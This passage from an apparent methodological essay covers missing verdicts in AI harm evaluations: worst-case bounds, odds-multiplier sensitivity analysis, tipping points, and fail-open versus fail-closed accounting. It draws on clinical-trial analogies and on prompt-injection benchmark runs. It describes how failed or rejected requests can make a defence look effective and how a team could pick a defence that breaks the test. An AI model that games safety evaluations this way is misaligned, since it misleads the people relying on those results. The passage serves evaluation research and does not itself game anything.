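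More data doesn't necessarily narrow such a range. Gemini's range was 3.2% to 17.7% with three baseline runs per item, and 3.0% to 17.5% after a later round of data collection brought the number of runs to six, so its width stayed at 14.5 points. The extra runs made the baseline more precise but couldn't supply verdicts for the rewordings on which the judge had failed.

### Narrowing the range with stated assumptions

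Evaluators can usually defend some assumption stronger than "anything is possible" but weaker than MAR. Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, add such assumptions one at a time. In their hypothetical trial, 21% of outcomes are missing, and without further assumptions the treatment could change the risk of the outcome by −7 to +35 percentage points. If people whose outcomes are informatively missing (missing for reasons related to the outcome) are at least as much at risk as similar people with recorded outcomes, the range narrows to about 0 to 33 points. If, in addition, at most 80% of the missing outcomes are informatively missing, it narrows to 3 to 29 points.

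The same approach works for Model A. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions in the rows above it:

| Assumption added | Possible harm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% to 11.8% |
| Unscored responses are at least as harmful as scored ones in the same prompt category | 2.5% to 11.8% |
| The 100 responses in the lost file are typical of their prompt category | 2.5% to 10.8% |
| For the other 900, the odds of harm are at most five times those of scored responses in the same category | 2.5% to 4.4% |

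The first assumption is plausible for a judge that declines to rate dangerous text. It could fail if the judge also produces unreadable replies when the tested model's response is empty or garbled, because such responses are mostly harmless. Rubinstein and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where patients may miss appointments because they feel well or because they are too sick to come.

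The second assumption relies on the reason codes from the evaluation run. In the invented breakdown from earlier, a lost file caused 100 of the missing scores. For Model A, this assumption narrows the bounds by only one point, because the lost file accounts for a tenth of the missing scores. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) also used the type of missingness to tighten bounds, in a study of HIV prevalence in Malawi.

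Most of the narrowing comes from the assumption in the last row, which is also the one people are most likely to dispute. Stronger assumptions narrow the bounds but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The order of the rows at least shows readers which assumption they would have to reject to get a higher rate.

### An odds multiplier for the unscored outputs

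The last row can be turned into a full sensitivity analysis. Let the odds of harm among the unscored responses be k times the odds among scored responses in the same prompt category. (In the first section, k was a ratio of rates rather than odds.) If r is the scored rate in a category, the unscored rate is

k × r / (1 − r + k × r)

For k = 3, the harm rate is 2.9% among unscored low-risk responses and 21.8% among unscored high-risk ones. At these rates, about 6 of the 200 unscored low-risk responses and 174 of the 800 unscored high-risk ones are harmful. Adding the 180 harmful responses that the judge found gives 360, an overall rate of 3.6%.

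| k | Harmful among the 1,000 unscored | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 37 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 70 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 129 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 180 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 263 | 4.4% |
| 6.7 | 320 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 404 | 5.8% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 11.8% |

The row for k = 1 is the MAR estimate from weighting and imputation, and the first and last rows are the worst-case bounds. Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, introduced the multiplier for medical trials under the name "informative missingness odds ratio". They point out that an odds ratio always gives a probability between 0 and 1. With a ratio of rates, a multiplier of 12 would raise the high-risk rate from 8.5% to 102%.

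Another advantage of using odds is that k also equals the odds that the judge leaves a harmful response unscored, divided by the odds that it leaves a safe one unscored. In the earlier MNAR account of the high-risk responses, 198 of the 800 unscored ones are harmful. The odds of harm are 198/602 among the unscored responses and 102/1,098 among the scored ones, a ratio of 3.5. The odds of going unscored are 198/102 for harmful responses and 602/1,098 for safe ones, which gives the same ratio.

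### Tipping points

Evaluators often need to know whether the harm rate is below some limit. Suppose a developer has promised to release Model A only if its harm rate is under 5%. That limit is 500 harmful responses, and the judge has already found 180, so Model A fails if at least 320 of the 1,000 unscored responses are harmful. The tipping point is therefore a k of about 6.7.

A k of 6.7 would mean that the judge left about 75% of the harmful high-risk responses unscored, but only 31% of the safe ones. That difference is large, but not absurd for a judge with strict safety training. With a limit of 3%, the tipping point would be a k of only about 1.8, which is too low to be confident that Model A passes.

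Analysts of clinical trials use the same method when participants drop out. *A causal modelling framework for reference-based imputation and tipping point analysis* (White, Joseph and Best, 2017) considers drug trials in which nobody follows up the participants who stop taking the drug. The analyst has to assume how much of the drug's benefit these participants keep, then varies that assumption until the trial's conclusion no longer holds. If the conclusion fails only at implausible values, the missing data don't undermine it.

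*A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* works through an example with simulated patient questionnaires. The treatment effect disappears if the missing patients in the treatment group did 7.2 points worse than MAR predicts. Recorded differences between responders and non-responders accounted for 4 to 6 points, so a further unrecorded difference of 7.2 points is at the edge of what is plausible. The result already stops being statistically significant at about 4.7 points, where the 95% confidence interval begins to include zero.

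Model A also has a lower tipping point if its responses are treated as a sample of everything it might produce. When k is about 5, the estimate is 4.4%, but the upper end of its 95% interval reaches 5%. A developer who wants to be confident about future responses should therefore use 5 as the tipping point instead of 6.7.

So far k has been the same for both prompt categories. A two-way analysis varies two assumptions at once, here the k for each category, and looks for combinations that change the conclusion. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes such an analysis for the evoke and evoke+ trials. If k is 3 for high-risk responses, the overall rate reaches 5% only if about 146 of the 200 unscored low-risk responses are harmful. Since 1% of the scored low-risk responses are harmful, k would have to be over 250 for that category. The conclusion about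 Model A therefore depends almost entirely on the high-risk responses.

### Where a value of k can come from

A follow-up sample is the best source for estimating k. In the earlier example, reviewers found 20 harmful responses in a random sample of 100, which corresponds to a k of about 3.4. The 95% range for the overall rate was 3.0% to 4.6%, which corresponds to a k between about 1.9 and 5.4. That whole range is below the tipping point of 6.7, so Model A meets the 5% limit for these 10,000 responses with 95% confidence.

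With a follow-up sample for Model A, evaluators can estimate its harm rate directly and hardly need k. The multiplier is more useful for the next model, if the same judge scores it and there is no time for another follow-up. Reusing k assumes that the judge responds to harmful text from both models in the same way. Because this assumption is about the judge, it should be safer than reusing Model A's harm rate, but it could still fail if the next model writes much more explicit answers.

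Running the judge on responses already known to be harmful or safe can also provide an estimate of k. If a judge leaves 60% of the harmful responses and 30% of the safe ones unscored, k is (0.6/0.4) / (0.3/0.7), or 3.5. The test responses need to resemble the real ones, because a judge that declines only extreme material would decline more often on a test set full of it.

Recorded features provide a rougher benchmark. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest measuring how much the recorded features separate missing cases from observed ones, and using that as a guide to how large an unrecorded feature's effect could be. For Model A, prompt category alone predicts a harm rate of 7.0% among the unscored responses and 2.0% among the scored ones, an odds ratio of 3.7. If an unrecorded feature had an equally large additional effect within each category, k would be 3.7 and the overall rate would be 3.9%.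 They call this a heuristic, and unrecorded features could be stronger than the recorded ones.

If none of these is available, evaluators can ask experts. Higgins and colleagues recommend starting from the reasons annotations are missing, which would give each reason code its own multiplier. For Model A's gaps, an evaluator might use 5 for judge refusals and blocked calls, 2 for unreadable replies and 1 for the lost file, which gives an estimate of 4.1%.

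They also tried multipliers of 2 and ½ on 17 trials of the antipsychotic drug haloperidol. The original analysis found that patients on the drug were 1.57 times as likely to improve as patients on placebo. Across every combination of 2 and ½ for the two groups, the figure stayed between 1.41 and 1.76. Only the worst case, in which every missing patient on haloperidol failed to improve and every missing patient on placebo improved, could have overturned the conclusion.

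These values seem to have become something of a default. *Ovulation triggers in unassisted reproduction, an old question still unanswered*, a review of fertility treatments, reports choosing its multipliers by expert opinion, yet it also uses 2 and ½ for clinical pregnancy. The original analysis found no clear effect, but even these modest multipliers, 2 for treated women and ½ for the others, made the effect statistically significant. An upper limit of 2 is probably too low for a judge that refuses to read dangerous text, since the follow-up sample in the worked example points to 3.4. Evaluators should agree on a plausible range before they calculate the tipping point, or they will be tempted to choose one that stops just short of it.

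### Selection models

Selection models are meant to estimate from the data what analysts must judge for themselves when they use the multiplier. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version in the 1970s to study wages, which researchers see only for people who have jobs. It uses one equation to predict the outcome and another to predict whether the outcome is recorded, and it allows the unexplained parts of the two equations to be correlated. For harm, a correlation would mean that something missing from the log makes responses both more harmful and less likely to be scored. The software estimates the correlation and produces a single corrected rate.

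That correction comes from the model's assumptions, mainly that the unexplained parts follow a bell-shaped distribution. Suppose a judge rates severity from 0 to 10 and scores hardly any responses above 7. An analyst who assumes that severity is bell-shaped may conclude that the judge skipped many severe responses, while one who assumes that severe responses are rare may conclude that it skipped very few. Both assumptions can fit the recorded scores equally well, as we would expect from the proof by Molenberghs and colleagues.

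The method is more convincing with an instrumental variable, like the strict and lenient review cut-offs suggested earlier for deployment logs. In an evaluation run, evaluators can create one by giving the judge one of two sets of instructions, chosen at random for each high-risk response:

| Instructions | Coverage | Harmful among scored | Scored harmful, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 60% | 8.5% | 5.1% |
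| Version B | 80% | 12.0% | 9.6% |

The harm rate rises with coverage, which is evidence against MCAR within the high-risk category. The analyst can estimate the rate at full coverage only by extending a trend beyond the data. A straight line through the third column gives 15.5% at 100% coverage, while one through the last column gives 14.1%. Nothing in the table favours one line over the other, and a curve could give a quite different answer.

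Bounds don't require choosing a line. Version A puts the high-risk rate between 5.1% and 45.1%, and Version B puts it between 9.6% and 29.6%. Because assignment was random, the true rate is the same for both versions apart from chance, so it must lie in both ranges. Here the overlap is all of Version B's range, but an overlap can also be narrower than any single range. Manski gives an example of three clinicians whose patients' survival rates are between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%, respectively. If the patients are alike, the survival rate must be between 50% and 60%.

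Both approaches require the instructions to affect only whether the judge gives a verdict, not which verdict it gives. This may not hold, since Weng and colleagues found that rewording a policy without changing its meaning changed some judges' verdicts.

### Are wide bounds any use?

In the 1950s, the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers. By 1977, Cochran thought the resulting errors were too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly objects that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect often include zero and so can't show whether the treatment helps or harms. For Model A, the bounds include the 5% limit, so a developer deciding whether to release the model can't tell from them whether it passes.

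Manski replies that the width shows how much of a more precise answer comes from assumptions. The MAR estimate for Model A replaces a range of 10 percentage points with a single figure, 2.5%, without any new verdicts. Manski thinks MAR is rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. People who disagree about k can still agree on the range from 1.8% to 11.8%, and they can ask anyone who quotes 2.5% to explain why k should be 1.

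This seems right, though incomplete, and the bounds settle some questions. Model A fails a limit of 1.5% and passes a limit of 12%, whatever the unscored responses contain. Publishing only the upper bound would be fail-closed accounting. Bounds on the difference between two models are wider still, because each model's unscored responses could be harmful or harmless. But Cochran's complaint is fair when the bounds are the only result, because a developer with a limit of 5% still has to make a decision, and the bounds don't show whether Model A passes.

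New verdicts narrow the range without any need to justify a value of k, but proving that Model A meets the 5% limit by bounds alone would take many of them. If a fifth of the unscored responses are harmful, reviewers would have to read about 850 of the 1,000. They would find 170 harmful responses, bringing the total to 350, and even if the remaining 150 were all harmful, the total would not exceed 500. With only 100 reviews, the random follow-up sample put the upper end of the 95% range at 4.6%.

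## Counting unscored outputs as harmful

A release decision usually needs a single number. Evaluators who can't estimate the missing verdicts can still produce one by giving every unscored output the same verdict. Fail-closed accounting counts them all as harmful and gives Model A the upper worst-case bound, 11.8%. Fail-open accounting counts them all as safe and gives the lower one, 1.8%. (The terms come from security engineering, where a gate that fails closed lets nobody through when it breaks.)

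If Model A's true rate is 3.8%, as the follow-up sample indicated, the fail-open figure is 2 percentage points too low and the fail-closed figure is 8 points too high. Fail-closed accounting would then be less accurate, so the case for it has to rest on the direction of the error and the incentives each policy creates.

### How unscored outputs come to count as safe

Evaluators seldom choose fail-open accounting explicitly. It usually comes from software that has only two verdicts and records anything other than a successful attack as a failed one. Agent Security Bench (ASB), which tests whether AI agents follow malicious instructions planted in the material they work with, works this way. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, ran it on 400 cases per agent.

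In four of their runs, two with Gemma-3-27B and two with Qwen3.5-9B, ASB's software opened each conversation in a format that these models don't accept. The server rejected all 400 requests in each run, so none reached a model, yet ASB reported an attack success rate of 0% for all four runs. Four partial runs with K2-Horizon-375B also scored 0% because every request ended in an API error.

Partial failures are harder to spot than a run in which nothing worked. When Bounite and Iklassov tested a defence that puts markers around the user's task, the server rejected 71 of Mistral-Nemo-12B's 400 cases in one run, compared with 4 without the defence. ASB counted the 71 as failed attacks, which gave an attack success rate of 30.0%. The rate without the defence was 30.5%, so the defence seemed to make no difference. But among the 329 cases that reached the model, 120 attacks succeeded, or 36.5%.

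The same thing can happen when a file is missing. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, review tools for automated security testing and describe a system they built. One of its agents occasionally finished without writing its results. If nothing checks for the file, the next stage skips a whole class of vulnerabilities, and the final report looks clean. They added a few lines of ordinary code to detect and record the gap.

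In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, a study of how models respond to disguised requests, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) list twelve defects in their own measurements, six of which made models look safer than they were. In one case, their software recorded "false" when it couldn't tell whether a model had understood a request, so unmeasured items looked like failures to understand. They fixed this by allowing a third value. They argue that a broken safety evaluation returns "no attack succeeded" by default, and that this result doesn't prompt anyone to look for a bug. Twelve defects from one project are a small sample, and one of them exaggerated the success of attacks, but their explanation for the pattern is convincing.

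### The effect on a scorer's verdicts

Noumi and colleagues derive a formula for how a scorer's likelihood ratio changes when software records unscoreable attempts as failed attacks. This ratio is the scorer's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. The higher it is, the more a positive verdict should raise our confidence that an attack succeeded.

Let u1 be the chance that a successful attack can't be scored, and u0 the chance that an unsuccessful one can't. The scorer can flag a successful attack only if it can score it, so its observed sensitivity is the true sensitivity × (1 − u1). Its observed false positive rate is likewise the true one × (1 − u0). Dividing the first by the second gives

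observed likelihood ratio = true likelihood ratio × (1 − u1) / (1 − u0)

The last fraction distorted the complete-case odds in the first section. One example in the review is a simple scorer with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false positive rate, which gives a ratio of 3. If 5% of attacks succeed, only 14% of its positive verdicts are correct. With Model A's values (u1 = 53%, u0 = 8%), the ratio drops to about 1.5 and the share of correct positives to about 7%.

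The formula captures only part of the error in a harm rate. If u1 and u0 are both 20%, the likelihood ratio stays at 3, but the scorer reports a fifth fewer successful attacks because unscored attempts remain in the denominator as failures. Fail-open accounting therefore lowers the harm rate even when annotations are missing completely at random (MCAR) and the complete-case rate would be right on average.

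Noumi and colleagues also claim that the bias mostly affects the most severe findings. They reason that providers tend to block or cut off a response when the attack is working, so u1 should usually exceed u0. They confirmed that PyRIT, an open-source tool for testing AI systems, records unscoreable attempts as failures, but they didn't measure u1, u0, or the severity of the lost cases. The claim about severity is therefore untested, though it is plausible and consistent with the evidence on judge refusals.

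### Why evaluators might count them as harmful

Fail-closed accounting can't understate the harm rate because of missing annotations. (It can still understate it if the judge passes harmful outputs, or if the population leaves out the riskiest users.)

Counting unscored outputs as harmful also removes any benefit from breaking the scorer. Suppose the next version of Model A writes in a style that the judge can't parse, and the judge fails to score 100 of the 180 harmful responses it used to catch. The fail-open rate falls from 1.8% to 0.8%, and the complete-case rate falls from 2.0% to 0.9%. The fail-closed rate stays at 11.8%. If the judge fails to score safe responses instead, the fail-closed rate goes up.

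Bounite and Iklassov include this problem in their threat model. Developers benefit if their defence makes the server reject requests, because ASB counts each rejection as a stopped attack. Even without intending to exploit this, a team that tries twenty defences and keeps the one with the lowest score could easily pick one that breaks the test.

The third advantage is that better coverage pays. Suppose the developer spends money on scoring all 1,000 missing responses and finds 200 harmful ones:

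| Published rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Complete-case | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Fail-open | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| Fail-closed | 11.8% | 3.8% |

The developer's improvement roughly doubles the published harm rate under the first two policies but cuts it by two thirds under fail-closed accounting.

### A release rule

Suppose the developer will release Model A only if its fail-closed rate is no higher than 5%, or 500 responses. The count is now 1,180, so at least 680 of the 1,000 unscored responses must turn out to be safe. If reviewers read them in random order and a share h is harmful, they need about

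680 / (1 − h)

reviews, which is the 850 from the previous section if h is 20%.

| Harmful among the unscored | Reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 680 |
| 10% | 756 |
| 20% | 850 |
| 30% | 972 |
| More than 32% | Model A can't pass |

Fixing the pipeline can replace many of these reviews. In the invented breakdown from earlier, a lost file and unreadable replies account for 340 of the missing scores. If the evaluators recover all 340 scores and find 320 safe responses and 20 harmful ones, they need only 360 more safe responses. The judge declined the other 660 responses or its filter blocked them, and 480 of them are safe. Reviewers would have to read about 495 of the 660 to find those 360, instead of 850 of the original 1,000.

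Even 495 is a lot of dangerous text to read, and the rule requires more certainty than most decisions need. The random follow-up sample of 100 responses put the upper end of the 95% range at 4.6%, also below the limit. A more practical rule would count unscored outputs as harmful until a random follow-up sample gives a better estimate, then apply the limit to the upper end of that estimate's 95% range. The developer still couldn't gain from missing scores, but would have to review only 100 responses instead of 850. The strict version makes more sense for harms so serious that a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding the rate below the limit is too high.

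### What the fail-closed rate measures

Of the 1,180 responses that count as harmful under fail-closed accounting, 1,000 (85%) have no score. The harm rate therefore mostly measures how reliable the evaluation software is. If a server outage leaves another 500 safe responses unscored, the rate rises from 11.8% to 16.8% even though Model A hasn't changed.

A better pipeline can also hide a model that has become worse. Suppose the developer releases a new version of Model A and switches to a more reliable judge at the same time:

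| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Known harmful | 180 | 700 |
| Unscored | 1,000 | 200 |
| Harmful among the unscored | 200 | 40 |
| True harm rate | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Fail-closed rate | 11.8% | 9.0% |
| Fail-open rate | 1.8% | 7.0% |

The harm rate has nearly doubled, but the fail-closed rate has fallen by almost 3 points. The fail-open rate correctly shows an increase here, but overstates it as nearly fourfold.

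Lower limits make this problem worse. A model with no harmful outputs can meet a fail-closed limit of 5% only if coverage is at least 95%. For a limit of 0.1%, evaluators could leave no more than 10 of 10,000 outputs unscored. Some of the judges described earlier left far more than that unscored, so the limit would measure the judge's coverage rather than the model's harmfulness.

Fail-closed rules cause a different problem when developers use them to filter training data, because they discard harmless responses. Suppose a developer wants to train another model on Model A's responses. Dropping every harmful or unscored response removes 1,180, of which 800 are harmless. If 300 of the high-risk responses are harmful, as in the earlier account, the filter removes about 35% of the harmless responses to high-risk prompts but only 2.5% of the harmless responses to low-risk ones. Many of the harmless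 high-risk responses it removes would be refusals or careful answers to dangerous questions, which the developer probably most wants to keep.

In a larger collection, the discarded responses would be concentrated in the topics that the judge often leaves unscored. A filter built on the judge that returned no score for a quarter of the calls in the COVID-19 task would remove a lot of ordinary medical writing. A fail-open filter, which keeps unscored responses, would instead leave 200 harmful responses in the training set. Losing 800 harmless responses to exclude 200 harmful ones is acceptable if the harmful ones are instructions for making weapons, but probably not if they are only mildly rude.

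Using a judge to approve an agent's actions while the agent works involves a similar trade-off. Bounite and Iklassov show a judge the same proposed action three times, with the evidence in a different order each time. Unless all three verdicts agree, the system blocks the action or passes it to a person. On 98 proposed actions, the three most stable judges each gave inconsistent verdicts on 5% to 11%, which people could plausibly handle. The four weaker judges did so on 38% to 65%, so a person would have to check about half of the proposed actions.

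### Blank answers in exams

Knowledge benchmarks often use a policy close to fail-closed accounting. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japan's licensing exams for 11 health professions and counted refusals, unreadable answers, server errors and lost results as wrong. This gives every model the same denominator and prevents a model from raising its accuracy by skipping hard questions. They also point out that a refusal isn't a correct answer, which is what an exam measures.

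The policy is easier to defend for an exam than for a harm rate. A blank exam answer is usually the tested model's own failure, and a human candidate would get no marks for it either. In a harm evaluation, the tested model has usually answered and the judge has failed. (The exam policy is harder to justify for timeouts and lost files, which aren't the model's fault.)

Even so, it distorted one of the benchmark's main results. To find out how much models rely on images, Xun and colleagues asked 2,579 questions twice, once with the image and once without, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. GPT-5 mini declined 20.3% of the questions without an image and GPT-5 declined 11.2%, typically because the figure was missing. The researchers report the gain from the image, in percentage points, under three treatments of these refusals:

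| Treatment of refusals | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 22.9 | 23.1 |
| Leave out | 17.0 | 12.2 |
| Fill in with the accuracy of forced guesses | 20.1 | 18.1 |

The last row comes from a second attempt, in which the researchers told the models to guess on the questions they had declined. Both got about 25% right, a little above the 20% expected by chance. Like a follow-up sample, this attempt supplies the missing answers, and it is probably the best of the three estimates.

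Xun and colleagues say that counting refusals as wrong is the most conservative choice. That is true for a model's accuracy, but this method gives the largest of the three figures for the gain from images. It exaggerates the gain because the refusals mostly lower the accuracy without images. GPT-5 mini also appears to gain slightly more from images than GPT-5 under this method, but it gains less under the other two.

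### Missing outcomes in clinical trials

Medical researchers have used a similar rule for much longer. The Russell Standard for smoking cessation trials requires them to assume that participants who don't report back are still smoking. *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data* estimates from an informal review that about 80% of reports on such trials make this assumption. HIV trials often use a method from the US Food and Drug Administration that counts a missing viral load result as a treatment failure, as *Standard versus double dose dolutegravir in patients with HIV-associated tuberculosis* explains.

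The behavioural argument for the smoking rule is that people who quit are usually keen to say so, while those who fail are embarrassed. *An exploration of the missing data mechanism* considers the evidence for this weak, since the supporting study had only fifty participants with missing outcomes, all in a hospital setting. It also objects that the rule, like other methods that fill in each missing value only once, can make standard errors far too small. The same would happen with Model A, where an ordinary 95% interval around the fail-closed rate runs from about 11.2% to 12.4%, which looks precise but is far from 3.8%.

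Missing results can account for much of a failure rate when they are counted as failures. *Efficacy, safety, and anti-inflammatory properties of the switch to a doravirine-based regimen* followed 134 older people with HIV. After 24 weeks, 107 had the virus under control, 7 did not and 20 had no result. The study reports a success rate of 79.8% with the missing results counted as failures and 93.9% with them left out. Thirteen of the 20 came back by week 48 and completed the follow-up, so many of the gaps were probably missed visits rather than abandoned treatment.

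In *Imputation strategies when a continuous outcome is to be dichotomized*, Floden and Bell (2019) tested the rule in simulated trials of two treatments with true response rates of 25.6% and 10.6%, a difference of 15 points. With 30% of outcomes missing, counting the missing outcomes as failures always made both estimated response rates too low. The estimated difference between the treatments ranged from about 36% too small to 8.5% too large, depending on why patients dropped out.

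The missing-as-failure rule led to more serious errors when one group lost more patients than the other. In simulated trials of equally good treatments, the rule produced a statistically significant difference 16% to 31% of the time, when it should have done so about 5% of the time. Multiple imputation stayed below 5%. Floden and Bell deleted outcomes in ways that made them missing at random (MAR), which favours imputation, but the rule's errors don't depend on that advantage.

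They also tried the rule on data from a depression trial with 172 patients. With a quarter of the outcomes missing, 46.4% of patients on the drug and 27.3% of those on placebo counted as improved. They then deleted outcomes until 40% were missing. The figures fell to 38.1% and 25.0%, and the drug's advantage was no longer statistically significant, although no patient's condition had changed. With multiple imputation, the estimated advantage barely changed, from 21.9 points to 22.6.

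Some researchers defend the rule without assuming anything about how the missing patients fared. Their definition of failure includes having a missing outcome or stopping treatment, so these patients count as failures by definition. *Effectiveness and Safety of Baricitinib for Juvenile Idiopathic Arthritis–Associated Uveitis* justifies its rule this way, citing an international guideline on trial statistics. A patient counts as a responder only if they meet the clinical criteria and are still on the treatment.

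Counting unscored outputs as harmful answers a less useful question. *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data* points out that quitting smoking improves people's health even if they never report it. Similarly, a harmless response doesn't hurt users even if it was never scored. The 11.8% figure for Model A is exactly the share of its responses that are "harmful or unscored". That is a fair measure of how many responses the developer can't vouch for, but it doesn't measure how many harm users.

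Researchers also disagree about whether the rule is the cautious option. *Following Up Nonrespondents to an Online Weight Management Intervention* describes Eysenbach's argument that assuming negative or neutral outcomes for all dropouts is the only way to avoid selection bias. Its researchers reply that weighting or imputation requires fewer assumptions when based on a model of why people dropped out, and they surveyed a sample of nonrespondents to build one. Their position seems stronger than Eysenbach's. It is extreme to assume that every unscored output is harmful, and for Model A, 100 reviews are enough to refute that assumption.

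The rule is still useful as a check. *Nicotine Dependence and Quit Self-Confidence in a Smoking Cessation Program*, for instance, counts missing participants as failures only in a sensitivity analysis.

### A separate verdict for inconclusive outputs

Evaluators can put unscored outputs in a third category instead of counting them as harmful or safe. Bounite and Iklassov mark a case "inconclusive" if it ended in a server error, a rejected request, a crash or a cut-off before the agent had acted, and they publish the inconclusive share beside every attack success rate. Noumi and colleagues use a similar verdict, "unscoreable", which also covers cases where the judge abstains, changes its answer when someone rewords its instructions, or never runs because the budget has run out.

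With three verdicts, Model A's result is 1.8% harmful, 88.2% safe and 10.0% inconclusive. This corrects the main fault of fail-open accounting, because the ASB runs in which the server rejected every request are now 100% inconclusive, with no attack success rate. It also helps with the main fault of fail-closed accounting. In the example with two versions of Model A, readers would see known harm rise from 1.8% to 7.0% while the inconclusive share fell from 10.0% to 2.0%. The possible ranges (1.8% to 11.8% and 7.0% to 9.0%) overlap, so the figures don't prove that the new version is worse, but they no longer look like an improvement.

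If people then calculate the rate from conclusive cases alone, the old bias returns, because this is a complete-case rate. Bounite and Iklassov compare Mistral-Nemo-12B with and without its defence on the 320 cases that reached the model in all four runs, and they acknowledge that the comparison applies only to these cases. The defence raises the attack success rate there from 30.3% to 35.6%.

Across all 400 cases, the defended agent's rate in the run with 71 rejections is between 30.0% and 47.8%, and the undefended agent's is between 30.5% and 31.5%. The defence could therefore have lowered the rate by up to 1.5 points or raised it by up to 17. An increase is more likely, because the rejections had ordinary technical causes, but this conclusion assumes that the rejected cases resemble the others.

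Bounite and Iklassov don't count a case as inconclusive when the agent receives a request and takes no action, because the test worked and the attack failed. This matters a great deal for another defence, a warning wrapped around the user's task. It stopped 110 attacks on Mistral-Nemo-12B in one run, but in 76 of them the agent didn't use any tools. Calling those cases inconclusive would hide the failed attacks. The researchers also publish how often the agent acts, because a count of stopped attacks alone wouldn't show that it had largely stopped working. In a harm evaluation, the equivalent is to count the tested model's refusals as safe and the judge's refusals as inconclusive.

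Adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", also depends on a complete log. In one run with Gemini 4 Argon, a content filter crashed the software in 16 of 400 cases. Marking these as inconclusive raised the attack success rate from 18.0% of all cases to 18.8% of the remaining 384. But Bounite and Iklassov note that some cut-off responses leave no trace in the log, so those would still count as failed attacks.

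If the inconclusive share has no consequences, a developer can still gain from breaking the scorer. If the scorer failed on 100 of Model A's known harmful responses, the harmful share would fall to 0.8% and the inconclusive share would rise to 11.0%, and many readers would look only at the harmful share. A release rule therefore has to specify how inconclusive outputs count. The simplest option is to add the two shares and compare the total with the limit, which is fail-closed accounting again. The developer can use the total for the release decision and keep the three separate counts to track how the model changes.

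## Comparing models and reporting the rate

Developers often publish a harm rate to compare a model with its predecessor or a competitor. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. If the judge scored fewer of one model's outputs than the other's, the rule for handling unscored outputs can determine which model scores better.

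Suppose Model B answers the same 10,000 prompts as Model A. The judge scores every response and finds 300 harmful, so Model B's harm rate is 3.0% under any rule for handling missing scores. Model A's estimates are unchanged from earlier sections.

| Treatment of A's 1,000 unscored responses | Model A | Model B | A minus B (percentage points) | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as safe (fail-open) | 1.8% | 3.0% | −1.2 | A |
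| Leave out (complete-case) | 2.0% | 3.0% | −1.0 | A |
| Assume MAR within each prompt category | 2.5% | 3.0% | −0.5 | A |
| Estimate from a follow-up sample | 3.8% | 3.0% | +0.8 | B |
| Count as harmful (fail-closed) | 11.8% | 3.0% | +8.8 | B |

If we assume nothing about the unscored responses, the difference could be anywhere from −1.2 to +8.8 percentage points. That range is 10 points wide because the judge left 10% of Model A's responses unscored and none of Model B's. When both models have unscored responses, the width is the sum of the two unscored shares. If the judge had also left 500 of Model B's responses (5%) unscored, the range would be 15 points wide.

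Model A is safer if fewer than 120 of its unscored responses are harmful. The expected number is 70 under MAR, but the follow-up sample suggests 200. The tipping point is an odds multiplier k of about 1.8, as it was for the 3% limit in the sensitivity analysis, so even a moderate tendency to decline to score harmful text could put the wrong model first.

An ordinary significance test wouldn't reveal this. The complete-case difference of 1.0 point is more than four standard errors, so the test would strongly favour Model A. The follow-up estimate favours Model B, but with much less certainty. For these 20,000 responses, the 95% range for the difference is about 0.1 to 1.5 points. Treating the responses as samples of everything the two models might produce widens the range to about −0.1 to 1.7 points, which includes zero. If a fifth were again harmful, reviewing 200 unscored responses instead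 of 100 would narrow this wider range just enough to exclude zero.

### When the gaps cancel out

Dropping unscored outputs can leave a comparison intact even when both rates are wrong. As the first section showed, it multiplies a model's odds of harm by (1 − u1)/(1 − u0), where u1 and u0 are the chances that harmful and safe outputs go unscored. Calling this fraction F and dividing Model A's odds by Model B's gives

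complete-case odds ratio = true odds ratio × (F for Model A) / (F for Model B)

If F is the same for both models, it cancels, as Bartlett and colleagues showed for logistic regression.

If the judge had left Model B's responses unscored at the same rates as Model A's (about 53% of the harmful ones and 8% of the safe ones), it would have scored about 142 of the 300 harmful responses and 8,893 of the 9,700 safe ones.

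| | Model A | Model B | Odds ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.8% | 3.0% | 1.28 | 0.8 points |
| Complete-case | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.28 | 0.4 points |

Both published rates and the difference between them are about half their true values, but the odds ratio and the order of the models are correct. In the original example, F is 0.52 for Model A and 1 for Model B, so the odds ratio falls from 1.28 to 0.66 and the order reverses.

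Two models can have the same coverage but different values of F. If a server outage had removed 1,000 of Model B's responses at random, both models would have 90% coverage, but Model B's complete-case rate would still be about 3.0%, and Model A would still look safer at 2.0%.

F can also vary between prompt categories. If the follow-up estimate is right and Model A's harmful responses split as described earlier, F is 1 for low-risk prompts and about 0.53 for high-risk ones. When F varies by category but not by model, the odds ratio within each category is correct, but the odds ratio for all prompts combined may be wrong.

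In *When Listwise Deletion Works*, Lin and Liu (2026) use a simulation to show that the bias from missing records depends on why they are missing. They simulated a treatment with a true effect of 1 and removed a quarter of the records in three ways, all missing not at random (MNAR). In two versions, comparing treated and untreated cases within groups of similar cases gave the correct effect. In the third, the chance of a complete record depended on the treatment combined with an unrecorded cause of the outcome, and the estimated effect was about 2 in two of the three groups.

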